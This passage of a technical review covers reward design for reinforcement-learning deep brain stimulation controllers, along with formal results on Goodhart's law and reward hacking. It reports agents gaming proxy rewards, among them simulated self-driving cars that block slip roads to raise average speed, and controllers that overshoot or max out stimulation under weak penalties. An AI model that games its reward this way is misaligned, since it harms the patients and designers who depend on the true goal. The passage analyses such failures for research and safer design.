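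Beta power fell when Carter and colleagues rewarded their agent for lowering conductance power. This seems to conflict with Goodhart's law, if the law means that rewarding one marker breaks its link with the rest of the disease. Whether it does depends on which relationship breaks down and on how hard the controller optimises.

### Four ways a measure can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms that often occur together.

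| Variant | What goes wrong | Medical case |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Picking the best score also picks favourable errors | A clinic tries many stimulator settings once each and keeps the one with the lowest reading, which was partly luck. |
| Extremal | The measure reaches a range where its old relationship to the goal no longer holds | Lowering a diabetic patient's blood sugar helps until it is so low that the patient loses consciousness. |
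| Causal | The action changes how the measure and the goal are connected | Paracetamol brings down a fever while the infection continues. |
| Adversarial | Someone with different aims exploits the measure | A surgical unit judged on its death rate turns away the sickest patients. |

*Embedded Agency* (2019) treats the regressional variant as the easiest to handle, because a statistician who knows the size of the error can correct for it. The extremal variant is harder to anticipate, since the relationship between the proxy and the goal may change abruptly outside the observed range.

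The causal variant can occur even when the proxy and the goal both improve. An antibiotic that kills the bacteria causing a fever improves both temperature and health. But the number of bacteria then no longer differs between patients, so the remaining differences in temperature have other causes and are a poor guide to who is well. Manheim and Garrabrant count this as a Goodhart effect because the correlation between temperature and health has collapsed. In the terms used for brain stimulation, it is also joint suppression through a shared process.

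### A weaker correlation can accompany a better outcome

Regressional effects show the same thing in numbers. Let $G$ be the real benefit of a stimulator setting and $M$ the measured fall in the marker, on a common scale where the average setting scores zero:

$$M=G+\xi$$

The discrepancy $\xi$ is whatever the measurement adds to or subtracts from the benefit. Suppose $G$ and $\xi$ are independent and normally distributed, with variances of 4 and 1. Choosing settings with ever higher values of $M$ then has two effects:

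| Settings considered | Correlation of $M$ and $G$ | Average benefit $G$ |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.89 | 0 |
| $M$ above 5 (the top 1.3%) | 0.54 | 4.6 |
| $M$ above 10 (about four in a million) | 0.37 | 8.4 |

The correlation weakens because the chosen settings all have similar scores, so the error accounts for more of the differences between them, but the benefit keeps growing. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this outcome "benign" and prove that for normally distributed quantities the correlation tends to zero even when the discrepancy depends on the goal.

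The outcome can be much worse if the discrepancy is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that enormous values are rare but not negligible. A stimulator might have a few settings at which electrical interference overwhelms the sensor and measured beta power is close to zero. A search for the lowest reading would find those settings, whether or not they helped the patient. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, showed that the tail of the discrepancy determines whether over-optimising a measure is useless (the weak law) or harmful (the strong law). They assumed that the discrepancy was independent of the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi dropped this assumption and constructed a case in which large discrepancies tend to occur where the goal is low. In that case, optimising the measure drives the goal to its minimum.

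These results treat optimisation as selection from a fixed population of options, which describes a search through a list of settings fairly well. They do not model a controller whose actions change the patient's later condition.

Choosing the setting with the best measured score also tends to overstate how good that setting is. If the 31 settings available to Gupta and colleagues' bandit were all equally good, and each was tried once with normally distributed error, the top-scoring one would on average appear better than it was by about two standard deviations of that error. Repeating the trials of the leading settings, as their algorithm does, reduces this error, but would not remove interference that recurs whenever the stimulator uses a particular setting.

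### When omitted goals compete for a resource

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, give the strongest formal case against leaving things out of a reward. In their model, a person cares about $L$ attributes of the world, $s_1,\dots,s_L$, and gives a machine a reward that depends on only some of them. More of each attribute is always better. The possible states of the world satisfy

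$$C(s)\le 0$$

where $C$ increases strictly with every attribute, so each attribute uses up some of a shared resource. Each also has a lowest possible value.

A hypothetical hospital ward has four goals: glucose control, pain relief, mobility and infection prevention. It gets a score for each, and limited staff time keeps the sum of the squared scores at or below 100. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use the same constraint in an example about online content recommendation. The ward's overall value is the sum of the four scores, but its scheduling program is rewarded only for glucose control and pain relief.

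| Stage | Glucose | Pain | Mobility | Infection | Rewarded sum | Overall value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Fully optimised | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The program first corrects the neglect of glucose and pain, and the ward improves. It then keeps moving staff away from mobility and infection control until the scores for both reach zero, their lowest possible value here.

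Their first theorem shows that if optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute must be at its minimum. Otherwise the machine could lower that attribute further, use the freed resource to raise a rewarded one, and score higher. The second theorem assumes that any change, pushed far enough in one direction, becomes either impossible or undesirable. Under that condition, if an omitted attribute can fall low enough, optimisation eventually pushes overall value below any given level.

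A pulse train that lowers two markers at once breaks several of these premises.

| Premise | Brain stimulation | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Giving up some of an omitted attribute always frees room for a rewarded one | False while both markers depend only on a shared process | Worsening the omitted marker gains nothing |
| Omitted attributes can become extremely bad | Limited, because frequency and current have upper bounds | The loss has a limit, though it may still be severe |
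| Optimisation continues until the reward can rise no further | Doubtful, because training is short | The controller may stop before the markers begin to compete |
| More of every attribute is better | False for markers with a healthy range | Even the rewarded marker can do harm through overshoot |

The first premise matters most because both proofs require that the controller can lower conductance power by raising beta power. It cannot do this when steadier inhibition of the thalamus lowers both together.

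Competition between the markers can return later, however. If the controller reaches a setting from which no adjustment lowers both markers, any adjustment that still lowers the target marker must leave the other unchanged or raise it. The average settings of the TD3 agent and the bandit may be related in this way, depending on the bandit's unreported conductance power.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, prove a milder result that needs no such extremes. In their model, an agent divides a fixed budget of effort between several kinds of quality, only some of which are evaluated. Even if the agent cares somewhat about the designer's real goals, it puts less effort into the unevaluated kinds than the designer would choose. Suppose there are two equally important kinds of quality, each equal to the square root of the effort spent on it. If the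 agent gives the unevaluated kind half the weight of the evaluated one, it spends 80% of its effort on the evaluated kind and 20% on the other, whereas the designer would split the effort equally.

Their model assumes that each unit of effort improves only one kind of quality. This assumption fails for a single stimulation current that lowers several markers at once, but leaving a marker out of the reward can still lead to too little treatment. Suppose each unit of stimulation $x$ lowers two markers by one unit each, and stimulation carries a penalty of $x^2/2$. A controller rewarded for one marker maximises $x-x^2/2$ and stops at $x=1$. A designer who valued both would maximise $2x-x^2/2$ and choose $x=2$. Both markers fall under the controller, but only half as far as the designer would choose. A fall in an unrewarded marker therefore does not show that leaving it out of the reward was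 harmless.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider two remedies. The first is to forbid any change in the omitted attributes. Every gain in the reward is then a real gain, but the machine must be able to hold those attributes steady. The second is to revise the reward at regular intervals, as a neurologist might at check-ups. This does not help in the worst case, because a machine could do great damage for a tiny gain before the first revision. If the machine worsens omitted attributes only as much as raising the reward requires, small steps are safe as long as the reward always includes the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resource they use.

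### Rewards that never disagree

A designer might hope for a proxy that is safe however hard a controller optimises it. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, make this precise. Let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be the expected returns of policy $\pi$ under two rewards. The pair is *hackable* over a set of policies if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

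$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi')$$

and *unhackable* if it does not. With an unhackable pair, switching to a policy with a higher proxy return can never lower the true return.

Their household example shows how such a pair can arise. A robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. If the robot's reward counts the attic and the bedroom, the pair is unhackable, because any gain in the reward is at least one point and neglecting the kitchen loses the owner at most one. If the reward counts only the attic, the robot earns more reward by cleaning the attic alone than by cleaning the other two rooms, but the owner gets one point less.

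Unhackable pairs become very rare once policies can vary continuously. A policy's *visit counts* record how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less. Its return is the sum of these counts multiplied by the corresponding rewards, so each reward acts as an arrow in the space of visit counts, and policies further along the arrow score higher. Let $R_1$ and $R_2$ be two such arrows at an angle $\theta$ greater than zero, and take a small step in the direction

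$$d=\frac{R_1}{\lVert R_1\rVert}-\frac{R_2}{\lVert R_2\rVert}$$

The first return rises and the second falls, each in proportion to $1-\cos\theta$. Such a step is always available if the set of policies allows small moves in every direction. Skalse and colleagues' first theorem follows. Over any such set, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies in the same order or one of them ranks all policies equally. Keeping only policies that already score well on the proxy doesn't remove the problem, because small moves in every direction remain possible among them.

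The second theorem applies to any finite set of policies in which at least two have different visit counts. It guarantees that every reward has at least one unhackable partner that ranks the policies differently and is not indifferent to all of them, but the designer's proxy may not be such a partner.

The TD3 agent controls two bounded settings, frequency and current. The bounds alone do not make two marker rewards unhackable, because both settings can still vary continuously within them. Even if the agent only chose among fixed settings, the markers would never disagree only if no change from one allowed pair of settings to another raised one marker while lowering the other. This is close to requiring that both markers reflect a single shared process.

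The bandit's list of 31 options is much easier to check. A simulator could compute conductance power and beta power for every option, then check all 465 pairs for any in which switching from one option to the other improves one marker and worsens the other. If there were no such pair, a designer could reward either marker without making the other worse, though only for that list and in that model.

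In Carter and colleagues' results, no stimulation, open-loop stimulation and the learned controller come in the same order on both markers, so the two rewards are unhackable over those three policies. But three policies are too few to prove much. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the definition to only two policies, a reference policy and the one that is best under a corrected proxy. Over two policies, unhackability means only that the rewards do not rank them in opposite orders.

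A hackable pair may also do no harm in practice. Skalse and colleagues point out that their definition counts policies with a low proxy return and a high true return, which a controller maximising the proxy is unlikely to find. The definition also does not account for how large a disagreement is or how likely training is to reach it.

### Why the true reward rises and then falls

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses the same space of visit counts to explain why a proxy often works at first. With finitely many states and actions, the possible visit counts form a *polytope*, a solid with flat faces. Training moves the policy through this solid in the direction that raises the proxy fastest until it reaches a face, then along that face.

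A fenced field gives a two-dimensional version. The proxy reward increases to the east, and the true reward increases in a direction $\theta$ degrees north of east. Someone walking east gains $\cos\theta$ of true reward per metre, which is positive as long as $\theta$ is below 90 degrees. The walker then reaches a fence that runs $\varphi$ degrees south of east and follows it. Each metre along the fence changes the two rewards by

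$$\Delta_{\text{proxy}}=\cos\varphi,\qquad \Delta_{\text{true}}=\cos(\theta+\varphi)$$

The proxy keeps rising, but the true reward falls if $\theta+\varphi$ exceeds 90 degrees.

Suppose the fence runs 60 degrees south of east, and the walker covers 100 metres before reaching it and 400 metres along it. With $\theta=45$ degrees, the true reward rises by 71 and then falls by 104, ending 33 below its starting value. With $\theta=20$ degrees, it rises by 94 and then by another 69. A smaller angle between the two rewards can prevent the fall. Each time the path meets a new face, the proxy climbs more slowly and the true reward may start to fall.

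Karwowski and colleagues tested how often this happens in small artificial environments, including grids, trees and randomly generated problems. They drew true rewards at random, made a series of proxies at increasing angles from each, and optimised each proxy with increasing strength. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. That figure depends on how they generated the rewards and environments, so it does not estimate the risk for a medical marker, which designers choose because it tracks a disease. The falls were less severe when agents gave less weight to later rewards.

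The geometry leads to a rule for stopping early. If the designer knows that the angle is at most $\theta$, training should stop when the proxy gain per unit of distance drops below

$$\sin\theta\,\lVert R_1\rVert$$

where $R_1$ is the proxy's arrow, measured only along directions in which policies can move. In the field, this arrow has length 1. At 45 degrees the threshold is 0.71, and the fence offers only 0.5, so the walker should stop on reaching it. At 20 degrees the threshold is 0.34, and the walker should go on.

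The rule prevented every fall in the experiments, but it reduced the reward by an average of 10 to 44%, depending on the environment. This loss occurs because the rule is designed for the worst true reward within the angle. If the true reward had pointed 45 degrees south of east, following the fence would have been an excellent choice. The designer also needs a reliable upper limit on the angle, because the protection can fail completely if the real angle is larger.

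A small angle between the proxy and the true reward is not always enough for safety either. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that can receive a very large reward at a final goal but must then spend a long time in an ordinary state. If the proxy also gives a relatively small reward for an intermediate step, the agent gets the highest average score by staying at that step indefinitely. The added reward turns the reward vector only slightly but moves the best policy to a distant corner of the polytope. Disease markers are intermediate steps towards health, so adding a small reward for a marker to a measure of recovery could cause the same problem.

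Limits on what an agent can do may matter more than the quality of its proxy. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) calls its version of this idea "Goldilocks' Law". In its model, a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe if its proxy conveys too little about the true reward, but the same kind of proxy can improve on existing performance if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. The model is abstract and does not specify how tight the limits on a stimulator would have to be. It supports treating the maximum current as part of the reward's safety case, because a poor reward may be acceptable over a narrow range of settings but dangerous over a wide one.

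### Staying close to a policy that already works

Under Skalse and colleagues' definition, almost every proxy is hackable. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, instead start from how designers choose proxies in practice. A designer picks a proxy that tracks the goal under some ordinary behaviour they have in mind. Laidlaw and colleagues call this behaviour the base policy, and later work calls it the *reference policy*. A proxy is acceptable if its correlation $r$ with the true reward is above zero over the states and actions that this policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

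In one of their simulations, a few self-driving cars share a motorway with human drivers. Under normal driving, a higher average speed goes with shorter journey times. When the cars are trained to maximise average speed, they block the slip roads, so traffic on the motorway moves freely while drivers trying to join have to wait. The true reward, in thousands, was −2.28 under normal driving and −57.38 after this training.

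Human drivers hardly ever stop indefinitely on a slip road, so the correlation under normal driving contained no information about what would happen if cars did. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty for visiting states and actions in different proportions from the reference policy. The controller maximises

$$J(\pi,\tilde R)-\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2},\qquad \lambda=\sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}$$

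where $\tilde R$ is the proxy and $\sigma$ its standard deviation under the reference policy. The term $\chi^2$ (chi-squared) measures how far the proportions have shifted:

$$\chi^2=\sum_{s,a}\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)^2}{\mu_{\text{ref}}(s,a)}-1$$

Here $\mu_\pi(s,a)$ is the share of time that the new policy spends taking action $a$ in state $s$, with later time weighted less, and $\mu_{\text{ref}}(s,a)$ is the same share for the reference policy. The penalty needs to be larger when the correlation is weaker.

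Suppose a clinician's usual programme applies strong stimulation 10% of the time, and a learned controller applies it 50% of the time. If nothing else changes, $\chi^2$ is 1.78 and its square root is 1.33. With $r=0.9$, the correlation term $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ is 0.44, so the penalty is 0.58 standard deviations of the proxy. The theory guarantees a true improvement only if the proxy improves by more than this penalty. If the clinician never uses strong stimulation, $\chi^2$ is infinite and there is no guarantee.

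With the best version of this penalty, the true reward in the traffic simulation rose to −1.15, better than normal driving and not far from the −0.93 of a policy trained on the true reward. Penalising differences in the actions chosen in each state instead, as developers of language models commonly do, worked less well in the four environments where decisions affected later states. For example, a small change in each dose can eventually bring a patient into a condition that the reference policy never produces.

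Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, extend the method by considering every true reward that has correlation $r$ with the proxy and optimising for the worst of them. Let $P$ be the improvement in the proxy, in standard deviations. The two guarantees for the improvement in the true reward, also in standard deviations, are

$$\text{Laidlaw: }\ \frac{P-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}}{r}\qquad\qquad \text{Liu: }\ rP-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-P^2}$$

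In the stimulation example, a proxy improvement of one standard deviation guarantees a true improvement of 0.47 by the older formula and 0.52 by the newer one. The newer bound is never lower, but both become positive at the same point, when

$$\frac{P}{\sqrt{\chi^2}}>\sqrt{1-r^2}$$

This is Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule in another form. A correlation is the cosine of an angle, so $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ is the sine of that angle, and the left side is the proxy gain per unit of distance from the reference policy. The methods all use a proxy only while it improves quickly relative to how far the policy has moved, and they differ mainly in how they measure that distance.

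Liu and colleagues also found that the original method's controllers still visited states that the reference policy never did, because the neural network used to estimate $\chi^2$ had too little training. Training the network more thoroughly reduced those visits in some environments. Another version of their method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. It did best when the list of features was right, but did worse when the true reward contained features missing from the list. A medical controller designed to protect a patient under every weighting of five known markers would therefore not protect the patient if a sixth marker also mattered.

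Both methods need a value for $r$, which designers cannot measure when the true reward is unknown. Laidlaw and colleagues report results for the penalty strength that gave the best true reward, a choice no one could make in practice. Liu and colleagues instead chose the $r$ with the best worst-case score, and acknowledge that there is no principled way to select it.

For a brain stimulator, the natural reference policy is open-loop stimulation, which uses one setting all the time. Every other setting then lies outside the reference policy, and any correlation between markers comes from fluctuations at a single frequency and current. A useful reference policy would need a range of settings, such as those a clinician tries during a programming session, with both markers recorded at each.

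### When both claims hold

Suppose that the unrewarded marker $U$ captures everything that matters to the patient, and that stimulation of strength $x$ affects the two markers as follows:

$$T=10-2x,\qquad U=10-4x+x^2$$

The target marker $T$ falls steadily, while $U$ falls until $x=2$ and then rises. A clinician's usual setting is $x=1.5$.

| Strength $x$ | Target $T$ | Unrewarded $U$ | $U$ compared with no treatment | $U$ compared with the clinician's setting |
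|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | same | worse |
| 1.5 | 7 | 6.25 | better | same |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | better | better |
| 3 | 4 | 7 | better | worse |
| 4 | 2 | 10 | same | worse |
| 5 | 0 | 15 | worse | worse |

Up to a strength of $x=2$, more optimisation improves both markers. Between 2 and 4, $U$ is still lower than without treatment, so joint suppression holds, but each further increase in strength raises $U$, as Goodhart's law predicts. From 2.5, the controller is hacking its reward by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, because the patient would be better off with the clinician's setting. Joint suppression ends at 4. Comparing a controller at $x=3$ only with an untreated patient would make the controller look successful.

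Suppressing both markers together conflicts with Goodhart's law only under a strict reading, in which optimising the rewarded marker must eventually leave the unrewarded one worse than it was without treatment. That prediction fails if every available setting acts on both markers through one shared process, or if the controller's limits stop it before the markers diverge. A weaker reading requires only that the correlation between the markers collapse, which is compatible with joint suppression at any strength of optimisation.

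If health depends on something that neither marker measures, both markers can keep falling while the patient gets worse. For example, torcetrapib improved two kinds of cholesterol, but more patients died with it than without it.

Carter and colleagues report only one trained controller, which gives one point on such a curve. Its beta power was close to the healthy model's, while the bandit's was about 45% below that value, if the two simulations are comparable. The bandit scores better, but a healthy brain needs some beta activity, so it could already be past the point where further suppression helps. The simulation cannot test this because it does not model movement.

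## Reward design in simulated stimulators: one marker or two, thresholds and energy costs

Carter and colleagues' TD3 agent and Gupta and colleagues' bandit both earned more reward the further their target marker fell, with no lower limit. Neither reward used the marker's healthy value, although a simulator can provide it. Other rewards level off at a limit, combine two markers, or count energy use only once the marker is under control. These choices affect how far a controller pushes its target marker and which settings it uses, and therefore what happens to the markers left out of the reward.

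### Below the healthy level

The simulated disease raised conductance power from its healthy value of 2,200 to 3,140, and the TD3 agent then lowered it to 1,260. The untreated and treated models were therefore both 940 away from the healthy value.

| Condition | Conductance power | Difference from healthy | Beta power | Difference from healthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 3,140 | +940 | 896,000 | +548,000 |
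| Open-loop stimulation | 1,360 | −840 | 361,000 | +13,000 |
| TD3 agent | 1,260 | −940 | 336,000 | −12,000 |
| Bandit | not reported | – | 189,951 | −158,000 |

If lower is always better, the bandit has the best beta power. If the aim is to match the healthy model, it comes third, behind the TD3 agent and open-loop stimulation, assuming that the two simulations are comparable. A designer who wanted the second ranking could reward

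$$r=-\left|m-m_{\text{healthy}}\right|$$

where $m$ is the marker. In a patient, however, nobody knows the value that the marker would have without the disease.

A marker can fall below its healthy level without causing harm. In Rubin and Terman's model, the thalamus needs only steady inhibition, so unusually weak pallidal oscillations do no damage. But in a living brain, beta activity changes with behaviour. Kuzmina and colleagues review recordings in which it falls during brief movements but not during long, repetitive ones. They also note that clinicians aim to suppress only the excess beta activity, not all of it.

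The timing of the oscillations may matter as well as their strength. Beta activity comes in bursts, and in the recordings that Kuzmina and colleagues review, movement was worse in patients with a larger share of long bursts (over 400 milliseconds) and better in those with a larger share of short ones (100 to 400 milliseconds). This has led to speculation that short bursts are useful, but the evidence is weak. If every burst counts as either long or short, a larger share of one means a smaller share of the other, so the two correlations are a single finding.

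Average beta power does not distinguish long bursts from short ones. One 600-millisecond burst per second gives the same average as four 150-millisecond bursts of the same strength. A controller rewarded for lowering that average therefore gets the same reward for removing the four short bursts as for removing the long one.

Gao and colleagues justify using beta power by saying that the healthy pallidum does not show the same oscillations. If that were strictly true, suppressing beta power would remove nothing useful. But in Carter and colleagues' healthy model, beta power was still more than a third of the diseased value. Some of this may be ordinary irregular firing, which has power at every frequency, rather than a rhythm. Either way, a controller that pushes beta power towards zero changes activity that the healthy model also has.

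Putting a threshold in the reward does not automatically prevent this. Ravivarapu and colleagues set a limit of 0.35 on their scale of beta power $P$ and defined the reward as

$$r=\begin{cases}\;\;\,\big(10\,(P-0.35)\big)^2 & \text{if } P<0.35\\[2pt] -\big(10\,(P-0.35)\big)^2 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Below the limit, the reward grows faster the further beta power falls. A drop from 0.35 to 0.30 adds 0.25 to the reward, while an equal drop from 0.05 to zero adds 3.25, thirteen times as much. The formula has no term for stimulation, although the paper describes the reward as discouraging unnecessary stimulation. In the best test reported, the agent lowered beta power only to 0.302, so it never entered the range where the incentive to overshoot is strongest, though a more capable agent might.

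An older design does not need a healthy value at all. Krylov, Tachet and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Framework for Deep Brain Stimulation Study*, simulated networks of 1,000 neurons and used the reward

$$r=-\big(X(t)-\langle X\rangle\big)^2-b\,|A(t)|$$

where $X(t)$ is the neurons' average signal, $\langle X\rangle$ is its mean over the latest 250 readings, $A(t)$ is the size of the pulse and $b$ sets the cost of stimulation. The agent loses reward when the signal departs from its own recent average. It therefore learned to hold the network near its natural resting level, which in one model was about −0.27, without being told that level. Single neurons went on firing, but out of step with one another. In the most strongly synchronised networks, the fluctuations of the average signal shrank about 33-fold.

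This reward avoids pushing the signal to an arbitrary level, but it penalises every fluctuation as if it were a symptom. In a patient, that would include the normal changes in beta activity that accompany movement.

### Limits on two markers at once

Gao and colleagues put both the error index and beta power in the reward and gave the agent no extra credit for pushing either below its limit. After each two-second step, it earned

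$$r=\begin{cases}100 & \text{if } EI<0.1 \text{ and } P_\beta<2.5\times10^{6}\\ 1 & \text{if only one of them was below its limit}\\ -1 & \text{if neither was}\end{cases}$$

where both markers are averages over the step. Overshoot earns nothing under this reward. The limit on the error index is loose, though. It allows the thalamus to fail once in ten signals, about a hundred times as often as in Gao and colleagues' estimate for a healthy brain.

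The gap between 100 and 1 gives the agent a strong reason to control both markers together. It also makes rare successes very valuable. Suppose one stimulation pattern brings both markers below their limits in a share $p$ of the steps and neither in the rest. Its average reward is

$$100p-(1-p)=101p-1$$

A pattern that always controls exactly one marker earns an average reward of 1, so the unreliable pattern scores higher once $p$ exceeds about 2%. An agent could in principle choose the unreliable pattern even if it fails on both markers 97% of the time. Raising the reward for controlling one marker, or penalising failure on both more heavily, would prevent this.

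The reward formula does not include energy. Gao and colleagues instead fixed the average frequency at 45 Hz, so the agent had 90 pulses to place within each two-second step and could improve its score only by changing their timing. After about 200 training episodes, it had found a pattern that lowered both markers well below their levels under evenly spaced pulses at 45 Hz. Evenly spaced pulses at 180 Hz lowered both markers further, but used four times as many pulses.

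Gao and colleagues present this comparison as curves over a ten-second test, without averages, so the size of the differences is hard to judge. But at the same number of pulses per second, changing only their timing improved both markers, as expected if both markers depend on how steadily the pallidum fires.

Gao and colleagues' reward included both markers, so the experiment does not test whether suppressing one also suppresses the other. They could test this by removing one of the two limits, retraining the agent and measuring the marker that no longer counted. The result could well differ from Carter and colleagues', because an agent that places every pulse has many more ways to lower one marker alone than an agent that sets only a frequency and a current. For example, Jovanov and colleagues' irregular pulse train repaired the error index but left beta power high. It would presumably have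 earned 1 instead of 100 under Gao and colleagues' reward, but it would have counted as a success under a reward for the error index alone.

Some controllers target only the thalamic relay. Lu and colleagues trained one in 2020 with temporal-difference learning, which updates its estimate of future reward after every step. In *Closed-Loop Deep Brain Stimulation with Reinforcement Learning and Neural Simulation* (2024), Cho, Lin and colleagues compared four learning algorithms in a model of the basal ganglia and thalamus. The best, a TD3 agent, used 67% less power than open-loop stimulation while keeping the thalamus's responses normal.

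Cho and colleagues' abstract reports thalamic errors and power use but not beta power, so it doesn't show whether beta power fell along with the errors. If the agent adjusted a regular train of pulses, beta power probably fell too, since regular high-frequency stimulation lowers both markers in related models. That reasoning wouldn't apply if the pulses were irregular.

### Counting energy only below a limit

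Nguyen and colleagues wanted a controller that would first suppress the disease and then save charge. With the values they used, their reward is

$$r=\begin{cases}-30\,(\beta-150) & \text{if } \beta>150\\[2pt] 3000\left[1-\tfrac12\min\!\left(\dfrac{E}{250},1\right)\right] & \text{if } \beta\le150\end{cases}$$

where $\beta$ is pallidal power between 7 and 35 Hz in square microvolts and $E$ is the root mean square of the current in microamps (µA). Above the limit of 150, energy does not matter, and each reduction in $\beta$ helps. Below it, only energy matters, so the agent gains nothing from further suppression. The untreated model has a $\beta$ of about 325, which costs 5,250 per decision.

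Their main controller is a *spiking neural network*, whose artificial neurons communicate in brief pulses, as real ones do. It reduced the target marker by an average of 45.2% over ten random seeds, with a range of 40 to 50% and a 95% confidence interval of 42.6 to 47.7%, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Nguyen and colleagues describe the effect as a broad reduction across the band rather than the removal of a distinct beta peak. The measure also rises when the neurons fire more often, even at random, so a fall does not by itself prove that a rhythm has weakened.

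The 80% saving in charge comes from a single 50-second run in which the model switched between healthy and diseased states. The ten runs did not test this saving, although the paper's abstract reports the two figures side by side. Nguyen and colleagues used the single run to compare the spiking controller with continuous stimulation, a two-threshold rule that switched the current on and off, and two other neural networks trained with the same reward.

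One of these networks received only each neuron's average firing rate. It reduced the current to its minimum and delivered 94.8% less charge than continuous stimulation, but did not lower the marker. The other, a *recurrent* network (one that keeps a memory of earlier inputs), received the full timing of the spikes. It held frequency, current and pulse width at their maximum throughout, which suppressed the marker but delivered 50.6% more charge than continuous stimulation.

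If the pulses were rectangular, the reported settings are enough to calculate how much reward each policy earned while the marker was below its limit.

| Controller | Frequency (Hz) | Current (µA) | Pulse width (ms) | Charge per second (µC) | Reward below the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous stimulation | 130 | 300 | 0.30 | 11.7 | about 2,640 |
| Recurrent network | 180 | 250 | 0.40 | 18.0 | about 2,600 |
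| Spiking network | 180 | 200–230 | 0.06 | 2.3 | about 2,870 |

The recurrent network delivered nearly eight times as much charge as the spiking one but lost only about 9% of the reward, because the formula divides the root mean square current by 250 µA, the highest current in a single pulse. The current is off most of the time, so even at maximum settings its root mean square is only about 67 µA, and the energy penalty never used more than about a quarter of its range. Dividing by 67 instead would have cut the recurrent network's reward to 1,500.

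Nguyen and colleagues attribute the contrast to the networks, and suggest that spiking neurons discourage the crude strategy of stimulating at full strength. That may be part of it, but when the penalty is weak, any network loses little reward by using that strategy. The penalty doesn't explain the network that hardly stimulated. Doing nothing in the diseased state was far from the best available policy, so that network failed to learn.

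The table also explains the 80% saving. Compared with continuous stimulation, the spiking controller used a higher frequency and a lower current, and these changes almost cancel. What remains is a pulse one fifth as long. At a current of 215 µA, these settings deliver

$$\frac{180\times215\times0.06}{130\times300\times0.30}\approx 20\%$$

of the charge of continuous stimulation, even if the controller never switches off. Since this accounts for the whole saving, the controller can hardly have reduced its stimulation in the healthy periods. A fixed train of short pulses might have done as well, but Nguyen and colleagues did not include one. They did show that the controller depends on its input, because the current dropped to zero when they cut off the signal. That rules out a policy that ignores the brain completely, but not one that uses nearly the same setting whenever it receives a signal.

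The two-threshold rule used the long pulses but still saved 57% of the charge by switching off when the marker was low. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that better settings would narrow the rule's disadvantage; such settings might even reverse it. With the spiking network's settings and the same time switched on, the rule would deliver about 9% (0.43 × 0.20) of the charge of continuous stimulation, less than half of what the learned controller used.

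The threshold did not prevent deep suppression either. During the diseased periods, the spiking controller held the marker at 46 on average, against a limit of 150, while the two-threshold rule kept it at 143. The controller could have gained at most about 130 more points by reducing its current while staying below the limit, but would have lost more than 2,800 by crossing it, so a wide safety margin was the sensible policy. To keep the marker near a chosen level, a designer would need to penalise values that are too low, or at least increase the reward for saving energy.

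An energy penalty can also conflict with other goals. The spiking controller raised the frequency to its 180 Hz ceiling because very short pulses kept the energy penalty low. Carter and colleagues penalised high frequencies because of their side effects, so their reward would penalise this low-energy setting. Nguyen and colleagues' model includes the thalamus and cortex, but they report no marker outside the reward and name the reliance on a single marker as a limitation. Their results therefore can't show whether the thalamic relay recovered.

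### A benchmark that rewards a narrow band

Kuzmina and colleagues' training environment, DBS-Gym, contains 512 neurons on a three-dimensional grid and has three levels. In the basic level, the electrode sits within the source of the beta oscillations. The spatial level separates the electrode from the source, and both stimulation and recording weaken with distance. The third level adds drift, in which the electrode moves, scar tissue gradually insulates it, and the neurons' natural frequencies change.

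The main reward penalises both power between 13 and 21 Hz, the lower part of the beta band, and stimulation energy. The controllers can change only the strength of each pulse. The table gives low-beta power as a percentage of its untreated value, and energy as a percentage of what constant high-frequency stimulation uses.

| Controller | Basic level | Spatial level | Drift level |
|---|---|---|---|
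| Constant stimulation | 20 / 100 | 34 / 100 | 30 / 100 |
| Random pulses | 86 / 50 | 89 / 50 | 97 / 50 |
| PPO | 66 / 95 | 72 / 93 | 86 / 99 |
| SAC | 27 / 88 | 36 / 87 | 37 / 89 |
| DDPG | 27 / 100 | 37 / 81 | 94 / 90 |
| IQL | 30 / 99 | 39 / 100 | 27 / 100 |
| CQL-SAC | 97 / 7 | 98 / 5 | 108 / 5 |

PPO, SAC and DDPG learned by acting in the simulator, and IQL and CQL-SAC learned from recordings of those three. SAC gave the best compromise overall, but it saved only 11 to 14% of the energy. CQL-SAC used 7% of the energy in the basic level and would have ranked first on energy alone, but it left low-beta power at 97%, which amounts to no treatment. DDPG performed well until drift began, then used 90% of the energy for a 6% reduction. Kuzmina and colleagues did not tune the algorithms individually, so the ranking is better evidence of how hard the task is than of which algorithm is best.

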